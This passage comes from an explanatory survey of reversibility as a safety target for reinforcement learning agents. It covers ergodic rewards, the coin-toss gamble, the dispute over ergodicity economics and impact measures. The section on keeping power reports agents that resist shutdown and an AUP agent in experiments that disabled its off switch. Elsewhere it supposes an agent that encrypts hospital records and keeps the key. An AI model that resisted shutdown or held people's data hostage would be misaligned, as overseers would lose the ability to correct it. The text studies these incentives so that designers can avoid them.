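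A more serious problem for a learning agent is that waiting may teach it nothing. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, uses the example of releasing genetically modified organisms to show that the irreversibility effect can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces the information. If the planner could learn the valley's value only by building on it, waiting would again be worth 6 and building 7. Similarly, the robot in Field learns nothing about Ledge by staying where it is. Waiting helps such an agent only if it can get the information elsewhere, such as from a mentor or a satellite map.

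### Averages over many agents and over one life

The other argument is that expected reward averages over all the lives an agent might have, although the agent has only one.

Baumann and colleagues define ergodic reward processes, in which the average over many lives matches the average along one, in a strong and a weak form. Let rₜ be the reward at step t under a fixed policy. The process is *strongly* ergodic if, with probability 1,

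E[rₜ] = lim (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/T as T → ∞, for every step t.

It is *asymptotically* ergodic if E[rₜ] only has to approach the long-run average on the right as t grows.

For finite MDPs, Baumann and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for each form of ergodicity. Rewards are strongly ergodic if the policy's Markov chain can get from every state to every other, doesn't move in a fixed cycle, and starts from its long-run distribution. They are asymptotically ergodic if the chain has a single recurrent class and doesn't cycle within it, in which case the starting point makes no difference in the long run.

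These conditions depend on the policy, so rewards can be non-ergodic even where the agent could undo everything. Suppose a robot starts in Home or Field at random, and its policy is to stay put. Half of these robots earn 1 per step forever and half earn 0, so none earns the mean of ½. Yet a robot at Home could walk to Field at any time.

### The delivery robot over a whole life

The delivery robot earns about 89 points per 10-step trip on the direct route, which carries a 1 percent risk of destruction, and 80 points per 20-step trip on the safe route. The direct route looks better per trip, and its advantage is larger per step.

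The comparison changes when we add up whole lives. A robot that always takes the direct route gets 90 points for each trip it survives, so its expected total after n trips is

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

After n trips, the safe robot has 80n points. It takes the lead at the 23rd trip, with 1,840 points against the direct robot's 1,839. But the direct robot makes two trips in the time the safe robot takes for one, so it takes the safe robot about 1,900 steps to get ahead, when both have expected totals of about 7,600.

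Expected total reward therefore already favours the safe route over a long enough horizon. The figure of 89 is misleading because it covers a single trip by a working robot and leaves out the later trips that a destroyed robot can't make.

Discounting can make the direct route score higher despite the same loss. If the points arrive at the end of each trip, then at γ = 0.999 the direct route is worth about 4,440 and the safe one about 3,960. At γ = 0.9999, the direct route is worth about 8,100 and the safe one about 40,000. A designer who wants the robot to take the safe route can lengthen the horizon by raising γ, without adding a separate penalty for destruction.

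Using the median instead of the mean makes little difference here. The median robot on the direct route completes 68 deliveries and earns 6,120 points. The safe robot matches that total after 1,530 steps, compared with 1,900 steps to match the mean.

Whether the owner can replace the robot matters much more. If a new one can start work immediately, the direct route is better as long as each replacement deducts less than about 4,900 points. The owner's loss is then temporary, even though each robot's destruction is still permanent.

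### The coin toss

Baumann and colleagues also give an example from economics in which the two averages move in opposite directions. A gambler starts with 100 and bets everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads increases their wealth by 50 percent and tails reduces it by 40 percent.

Mean wealth grows by 5 percent per round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But over a long run, heads and tails come up about equally often, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical gambler therefore loses about 5 percent per round, since √0.9 ≈ 0.95. For a gambler who starts with 100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are 225, 90, 90 and 36. The mean is about 110, but only one gambler in four is ahead.

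After 100 rounds, the mean is about 13,150 and the median is about 0.5. About 14 percent of gamblers have more than they started with, and only about 1 percent have reached the mean.

The gambler can do much better by betting less. Betting a fraction α of current wealth makes the mean grow by a factor of 1 + 0.05α per round, which is highest when the gambler bets everything. The typical growth factor is

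√((1 + 0.5α)(1 − 0.4α)),

which is highest at α = ¼ and falls below 1 when α exceeds ½. A gambler who bets a quarter each time typically has about 186 after 100 rounds.

Baumann and colleagues report that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to bet too much and ended with less than it started with. They describe three remedies that produced winning policies. The first trains the agent on changes in a transformed version of its wealth, the second adds an estimate of long-run growth to the objective, and the third repeats the same bet many times within each training episode. Researchers have so far tried these methods only in fairly simple environments.

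### Non-ergodic rewards without permanent losses

The coin toss involves no permanent loss. Suppose a gambler has lost 99 percent of the original 100 and starts betting a quarter of what is left each round. If money is infinitely divisible, the gambler will get back above 100 with probability 1, though it takes about 740 rounds on average. Ruin is permanent only if there is a smallest coin or a minimum stake.

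In the reverse case, the delivery robot's destruction is permanent, yet its rewards are asymptotically ergodic if it always takes the direct route. The chain has one recurrent class, in which the robot is destroyed, so both averages tend to zero. Baumann and colleagues call the robot's rewards non-ergodic, which is true only in the strong sense, because a working robot's early rewards are well above zero.

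So neither a gap between the two averages nor the absence of one in the long run shows whether an environment contains irreversible actions.

The long-run average is also a poor guide when every option is somewhat dangerous. If the safe route carried a one-in-a-billion risk of destruction per trip, a robot that took it forever would eventually be destroyed too. Both routes would then have a long-run average of zero, even though the robot would complete about ten million times as many deliveries on the safe route. Expected total reward would reflect that difference.

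### The dispute over ergodicity economics

The coin toss is the standard example of *ergodicity economics*, a research programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters. *The ergodicity problem in economics* (Peters, 2019) argues that economists use expected values in models of growth, where the average over time can be quite different. The programme instead proposes maximizing the long-run growth rate of one person's wealth. In the coin toss, that means betting a quarter of one's wealth each time, following a rule John Kelly worked out for gamblers in 1956.

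Mainstream economists don't recommend betting everything either. Expected utility theory averages the utility of wealth, and an extra dollar can add less utility to a rich person than to a poor one. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, an expected-utility maximizer bets a quarter of their wealth, as Peters recommends. The blog post *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020) quotes a press article that blurs the distinction between wealth and utility by describing the theory as choosing whatever maximizes wealth.

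Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two approaches for an investor who divides money between a safe asset with return r and a risky one with expected return μ and volatility σ. They recommend putting these shares of wealth into the risky asset:

growth rate: (μ − r)/σ²; expected utility: (μ − r)/(ρσ²),

where ρ is the investor's relative risk aversion. The two agree only if ρ = 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility. For example, if the risky asset returns 5 percentage points more than the safe one and has a volatility of 20 percent, the growth rule tells every investor to borrow and invest 125 percent of their wealth. An investor with ρ = 3 would want to invest only 42 percent.

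Critics take this as evidence that the growth rule ignores legitimate differences in how much risk people want to take. Toda concedes that the objection won't persuade anyone who already rejects expected utility theory. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) also criticized Peters in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, and Toda cites them among those who think his attack on expected utility theory rests on a misunderstanding of it.

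Toda objects that ergodicity economics makes too few testable predictions. For example, it doesn't solve the ordinary problem of how much to consume and save over three periods of life. Calling it "pseudoscience" seems too strong, though, because Toda accepts that the investment rule above is testable.

The defenders' best point is that a utility function doesn't remove the gap between the average over outcomes and the average over time. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) describes a gamble in which expected utility grows by 5 percent per round while each gambler's utility eventually shrinks by about 5 percent per round. On this view, logarithmic utility follows from how wealth grows when each gain or loss multiplies it, rather than from a taste for caution. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) adds that anyone who averages over possible outcomes should have to justify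 it, for example by pointing to a large group of similar cases. It also accepts that an average over time is useful only if there is enough time for it to take effect. This is a limitation for the coin toss, where 38 percent of gamblers who bet everything are still ahead after ten rounds.

The growth rule gives total loss more weight than expected wealth does. The logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a gambler who follows the rule never accepts any chance of losing everything, whatever the possible gain. The rule treats total loss this way because gains multiply what the gambler already has, so someone with nothing can never win anything back. The delivery robot's points add up instead of multiplying, so the growth rule reduces to average points per step and gives the robot's destruction no extra weight.

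## Is reversibility a good stand-in for avoiding catastrophe?

Most of the methods described so far protect an agent's ability to go back. Their designers ultimately want to prevent catastrophe, a very large loss of value, so these methods help only to the extent that catastrophe and the loss of that ability coincide. Cohen and colleagues state the connection most strongly, writing that in a communicating environment "there is no such thing as real danger".

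### Two claims and four cases

Reversibility is an imperfect stand-in for avoiding catastrophe because some catastrophes are reversible and some irreversible changes are not catastrophes. An agent that takes only reversible actions could therefore still cause a catastrophe, and it may also miss out on worthwhile changes that are irreversible.

| | Catastrophic | Not catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | Human extinction | Eating a meal, or adding one to an odometer |
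| Reversible | Enormous suffering, after which everything returns to normal | Moving a chair |

International agreements treat severity and irreversibility separately. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment calls for action against "threats of serious or irreversible damage", so either property is enough to justify action. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2006) proposes a separate rule for each. If a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. If a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case.

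The second claim fails for nearly everything people do. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back.

Counterexamples to the first claim are rarer but more troubling. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves (2023) imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, who all live in constant torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 the world returns to normal. If there are enough victims, this is as bad as extinction.

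A variant of the robot example shows the same thing. Suppose a rescue from Pit comes with probability 0.01 per step, but each step there gives a reward of −1,000. The robot then loses about 100,000 units per fall on average, as much as it would lose in an inescapable Pit with zero reward over a life of 100,000 steps. Yet this environment is communicating, and the best long-run average is still 1 from every state. Returning to Field restores the robot's future options but not the reward it lost in Pit.

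Some authors make the first claim true by definition, as Plaut and colleagues do for "catastrophe". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Greaves explains why someone might require permanence even though it isn't what makes these events bad. In the realistic cases, such as extinction or a lasting dictatorship, welfare stays low for the whole future, so requiring permanence keeps the focus on them and excludes the sadist. The same reasoning could justify using reversibility as a stand-in, but only where short, extreme losses are unlikely.

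"Permanent" also has two meanings. What the sadist destroyed is lost for ever compared with the future people could have expected in the 2020s. But at any time after 2200, nothing is missing from the remaining future. The first meaning corresponds to measuring regret from the start, and the second to measuring it from the learner's current state.

### How finely to describe the world

Whether a change is irreversible depends on which states count as the same. Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, describes a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands in front of the pool, and on the fastest route the robot kicks the bucket into the pool. The bucket water has a slightly different mix of salts from the pool water.

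If people care only about the amount of water, the robot can undo the kick by refilling the bucket. If they care about the mix of salts, undoing it takes a lot of work, and if they care about the exact molecules, undoing it is impossible. Any of these could be the right description, because the bucket might hold ordinary water, water prepared for an industrial process, or the last bath water of someone's dead husband.

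The robot can't avoid the bucket just to be safe, because almost every action destroys something that matters under some possible set of values. A robot that consistently avoided such actions would never do anything. Armstrong concludes that no measure of irreversibility can work without some information about what people value.

Several researchers replied on the forum where the post appeared. Alexander Turner, who proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), said that it hardly depends on literal reversibility, because it is meant to stop the agent from taking away people's power to get what they want, and molecules don't matter for that purpose. Michael Cohen argued that for most goals, a new mixture with the same salts would be as good as the old one. The loss is then roughly the cost of remaking the mixture, so AUP might penalize the robot more for spilling an expensive mixture without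 knowing anything about human preferences. This would deal with the industrial water but not the bath water, which nobody can remake and only one person values.

Another commenter, Donald Hobson, suggested counting a difference only if the agent can predict that it will matter later, for example by affecting a large amount of energy. A robot could then spill ordinary water but not water whose salts keep a nuclear reactor from exploding. This proposal also fails for the bath water. Purely physical measures can rank outcomes absurdly. Naiff and Goel describe an AI system detecting that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably change the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone would be trivial by comparison.

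Victoria Krakovna, who developed relative reachability, accepted the core of the objection, that a measure with no information about values gives the same penalty whether or not the bucket is precious. But she added that a measure can use some information about values and still be useful, as long as it needs less than a full account of what people want. For example, the designer could infer how much weight to give each state from how people have already arranged the world. Armstrong agreed.

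The designer needs some knowledge of values even to choose how to describe the world. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) wanted a general definition of low impact that could replace the search for safe goals. One of their proposals, as Naiff and Goel explain, describes the world by billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The features have to be coarse enough to leave out atoms but detailed enough to reveal a disaster. The forum post *Reversibility* points to a simpler test, based on what people can still do with an object. A glass lying on its side and a shattered glass both can't hold water. Once someone stands the first upright or glues the second together, people can fill it again, even if some of its atoms are missing.

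### What "can be undone" leaves open

Even after the designer has chosen the states, an action that "can be undone" may be one that nobody will ever undo.

One question is how likely a return has to be. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, consider a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. It would be strange to deny that this is a catastrophe, but Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss, and the loss isn't permanent if humanity escapes. Greaves gives a version in which the total chance of escape is about 1 percent. If the chance were instead 1 percent every year indefinitely, humanity would escape after a hundred years on average.

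If any positive chance of return made an action reversible, no action would be irreversible. Greaves notes that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity after extinction, down to the last atom. In a finite MDP, a fixed positive chance of return at every step makes eventual return certain, so a model that always allowed for such fluctuations would be communicating. Its diameter would be enormous, and classifying it as communicating would not make anyone safer.

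The speed of a return matters for the same reason. Suppose the robot falls into Pit with 100,000 steps of its life left and has a one-in-a-million chance of rescue at each step. It has a 9.5 percent chance of getting out in time, and on average it spends about 95,000 of those steps in Pit. Without any chance of rescue, it would spend all 100,000 there. The environment with rescue is communicating and contains no traps, but rescue reduces the robot's expected time in Pit by only about 5 percent. Similarly, if a loss takes two centuries to repair, nobody alive when it happens will live to see it repaired.

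*Hard to reverse decisions destroy option value* defines the reversibility of a decision as one divided by the direct cost of going back. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, relative reachability, ignores such costs and counts only time. If the agent can return to an earlier state in one step by sacrificing a huge amount of reward, that state still counts as almost fully reachable.

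In *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, Eckerström Liedholm counts an effect as reversible only if reversing it would be worth the cost. If cleaning up the first 80 percent of an oil spill is worth the expense but cleaning up the rest is not, the spill is 80 percent reversible, even if people could remove all of it. This measure is closer to what matters in practice, but calculating it requires knowing how much clean water is worth.

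It also matters who can undo the change. In an MDP, "some policy leads back" refers to the agent's policies, and everyone else is part of the environment. If an agent encrypts a hospital's records and keeps the only key, it can quickly restore them, so a measure based on the agent's own abilities gives the change little weight, even though the hospital can't recover its records unless the agent cooperates. Conversely, the robot in the rescue variant can do nothing to get out of Pit, and its return depends entirely on a rescue that the designer has written into the transition probabilities.

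Finally, a state counts as reachable if the best possible policy would return to it, but people may not follow that policy. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* suggests asking how much of an effect would remain if people came to regret it and changed their behaviour. For example, an issue that campaigners have brought to politicians' attention may stay on the agenda long after the campaigners come to regret raising it.

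Greaves raises a similar objection to measuring humanity's potential by what it could achieve if it always acted as well as possible. Many of the scenarios people fear, such as a lasting dictatorship, are dangerous because humanity is unlikely to act that way, so this measure leaves them out. The definition of reachability takes a maximum over policies, so it likewise leaves out the danger when the return depends on an agent that has no reason to make it.

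### When doing nothing is the mistake

An agent can also let a one-way event happen by doing nothing. Suppose an old wall has a 1 percent chance of collapsing at every step until someone props it up. If the agent waits a hundred steps, the chance that the wall has collapsed is 63 percent. The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so the agent incurs no penalty for waiting.

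Comparing each state with the starting state would penalize the wall's collapse. But by that standard the agent should also take the sushi off the conveyor belt before the customer can eat it. In both cases, something irreversible will happen unless the agent intervenes. The only difference is that people want the sushi eaten and the wall left standing, so a measure that doesn't depend on people's values must penalize both outcomes or neither.

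Sunstein argues that in climate policy, the seemingly cautious choice to "wait and learn" may close off options, because some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Similarly, a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation can cause irreversible harm.

Inaction can even forfeit a great deal of value without any catastrophic event. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of a planet where life might have arisen but never does. Measured against the best possible future, this is a catastrophe lasting billions of years, but they find it more natural to say that a very good event failed to happen. Either way, an agent that only avoids irreversible changes has no reason to help bring about such an event.

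### Keeping options by keeping power

An agent that has to keep every state reachable also has a reason to stay switched on. If the robot in the rescue variant has an off button but cannot switch itself on again, Off becomes a fifth state. At γ = 1, the robot can reach all five states from Home, but only Off from Off. With Home as the baseline, the relative reachability penalty for being off is therefore 4/5, the highest of any state. The penalty for being in Pit is zero, because the rescue always comes eventually.

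This incentive comes directly from the objective, because an agent rewarded for keeping states reachable loses that reward when it can't act. It doesn't depend on the more general argument that power is useful for almost any goal, which Thorstad disputes in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

One reply is to change the baseline. If someone is about to switch the robot off, doing nothing leads to Off, so Off becomes the baseline. The penalties at γ = 1 are then as follows.

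| Baseline | What the penalty counts | Accepting shutdown | Preventing shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | losses only | 0.8 | 0 |
| Home | losses and gains | 0.8 | 0 |
| Off | losses only | 0 | 0 |
| Off | losses and gains | 0 | 0.8 |

When the baseline is Off and only losses of ability are penalized, the penalty no longer gives the robot a reason to prevent shutdown, but nothing deters the robot from preventing shutdown to finish its task. Penalizing gains in ability as well, as AUP does, deters this.

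Penalizing gains in power has known drawbacks, such as that an agent can evade the penalty by building a helper. This reply also relies on the kind of argument that Thorstad disputes, because a penalty based on a few arbitrary goals detects a gain in power only if power makes those goals easier to achieve. Avoiding shutdown clearly does, since an agent that is off can't pursue anything, but it is less clear that subtler kinds of influence do.

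The experiments don't settle how much the baseline matters. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, the agent left its off switch alone under every penalty they tried. They think this is probably because disabling the switch was irreversible. But Turner and colleagues, who introduced this test, report that an AUP agent with the same baseline disabled the switch unless the penalty was so heavy that the agent would never finish an ordinary task either. The two groups implemented the penalty differently, and details like that can change the result of such a small test.

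### The case for using it anyway

Despite these problems, reversibility has an advantage over any target based on value, because it can protect people from mistakes about value. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robotic factory assistant whose reward function contains an error. The designers can correct the reward and lose little if the robot has only gone to the wrong place, but the correction comes too late if it has broken expensive equipment. They can guard against such damage without knowing in advance what the error is, by having the robot avoid damage that would interfere with many different objectives, since the right one is probably among those affected.

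A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent can switch a factory to a new production process that is better by 1 unit per step, according to the agent's reward function. There is a 95 percent chance that this is right, and a 5 percent chance that the new process instead does hidden harm worth 30 units per step. The factory will run for 10,000 steps. The designers will notice any harm after 100 steps and, if the change is reversible, undo it.

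| | Value if the reward is right | Value if it is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible change | 10,000 | −3,000 | 9,350 |
| Permanent change | 10,000 | −300,000 | −5,500 |

An agent that trusts its reward function expects 10,000 in both cases, so it has no reason to prefer the reversible change. A penalty on irreversibility would discourage only the permanent one. An agent that was properly uncertain about its reward could prefer the reversible change without such a penalty, but its designers would first have to give it a good account of how the reward might be wrong.

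Reversibility is also a less contentious target than value. Greaves observes that people disagree about whether even human extinction would be bad. Some views in population ethics give little weight to people who would otherwise never exist, some give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, and some people think that humans do other animals more harm than good. Designers would have to take a side to set a target based on value, but they can count extinction as irreversible without resolving these disagreements.

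A single measure of value also lets the agent trade one thing for another. Sunstein thinks that when environmentalists call a loss irreversible, they sometimes mean that the thing lost is different in kind from anything that could replace it, the main example being the extinction of a species. In Sunstein's view, this doesn't make the species infinitely valuable, but it does mean people should consider the loss separately instead of just subtracting it from a total. An agent that maximizes one number will give up a species for a large enough gain elsewhere, whereas a check for irreversible changes would at least flag the decision.

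American law uses irreversibility in this modest way. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve. Officials must consider these commitments before they act, but the law leaves the judgement about value to them and doesn't treat every such commitment as a catastrophe. Similarly, an agent that asks a person before taking an irreversible action leaves that judgement to the person.

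### Protecting value directly

The rival approach is to tell the agent to avoid large losses of value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Under this definition, the regime with a slight chance of escape counts as a catastrophe, because most of the expected value disappears when it takes over. If the hope of escape later vanishes, that is a second catastrophe. If humanity does escape, they call the gain an existential eucatastrophe. Greaves broadly supports this kind of definition but notes that "a large fraction" is vague and could reasonably mean 50 or 90 percent.

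Two versions of this target can classify the same case differently. A loss that eventually ends does not affect long-run value, which is used to define a trap, but it does lower expected total value. The table shows which cases count as serious losses under each version, assuming that the suffering leaves no trace in the state, the robot has 100,000 steps left, and life under the regime has almost no value.

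| Case | Certain return to the earlier state | Long-run value | Expected total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odometer moves on by one | yes | no | no |
| The robot falls into Pit, with a one-in-a-million rescue | no | no | yes |
| Enormous suffering, then full restoration | no | no | yes |
| A regime with a 1 percent chance of escape | yes | yes | yes |
| Extinction | yes | yes | yes |

Protecting long-run value removes the false alarm about the odometer but still misses both temporary disasters. Only expected total value gives the intuitive answer in all five cases, provided that value is measured correctly. If the reward function leaves out the vase, breaking the vase lowers neither long-run value nor expected total value.

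The agent must also distinguish between causing a loss and learning about one. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that is secretly permanent while people still hope to overthrow it. When they discover the truth, their estimate of the future's value falls sharply, but the discovery is only evidence that a catastrophe has already happened. An agent penalized for every fall in its estimate would have a reason to avoid finding out. If it thinks long-run value is equally likely to be 1 or 0, its estimate is 0.5. Finding out doesn't change the estimate on average, but it has a 50% chance of lowering it by 0.5, so a penalty that counts only falls would average 0.25. Greaves's preferred definition avoids this problem because it depends on what would follow if the event happened, rather than on what the event reveals.

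### When each target is enough

A simple bound shows when an agent can rely on reversibility. Suppose that an agent makes a mistake, that someone notices it after n steps, and that getting back to the earlier state then takes k steps on average. If c is the difference between the best and the worst possible reward per step, the mistake loses at most

c × (n + k).

Once the agent is back, it can do everything it could have done before, so it has lost only the steps in between. To use the bound, the designer needs to know how bad a single step could be, but not which states are good. The bound also shows what goes wrong in the two temporary disasters, since the slow rescue makes k enormous and the sadist makes c enormous.

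Reversibility is therefore enough if all the terms in the bound are small and the earlier state will be restored. The designer's description of the states must include everything people care about, someone must be willing and able to restore the earlier state, and the agent must not prevent this. Waiting must also be safe. A robot that rearranges furniture while its owner watches comes close to meeting these conditions. An agent that manages a power grid does not, because doing nothing can cause a blackout, and a blackout can kill people within hours even if it can be reversed.

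Protecting expected value is enough if the agent's measure of value is accurate for every outcome it can bring about and its model predicts those outcomes well. These conditions are plausible for a narrow task with known dangers, such as delivery by a robot whose designers know how bad a crash would be. They become less plausible as the agent gains more ways to affect the world, since each can lead to outcomes the designers never evaluated.

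Most cases lie between these two. Designers usually know some outcomes that would be terrible even if brief, and they can penalize those directly. For everything they haven't thought of, a limit on slow or uncertain returns preserves the chance to correct the agent later, but only if they notice the mistake and survive it.
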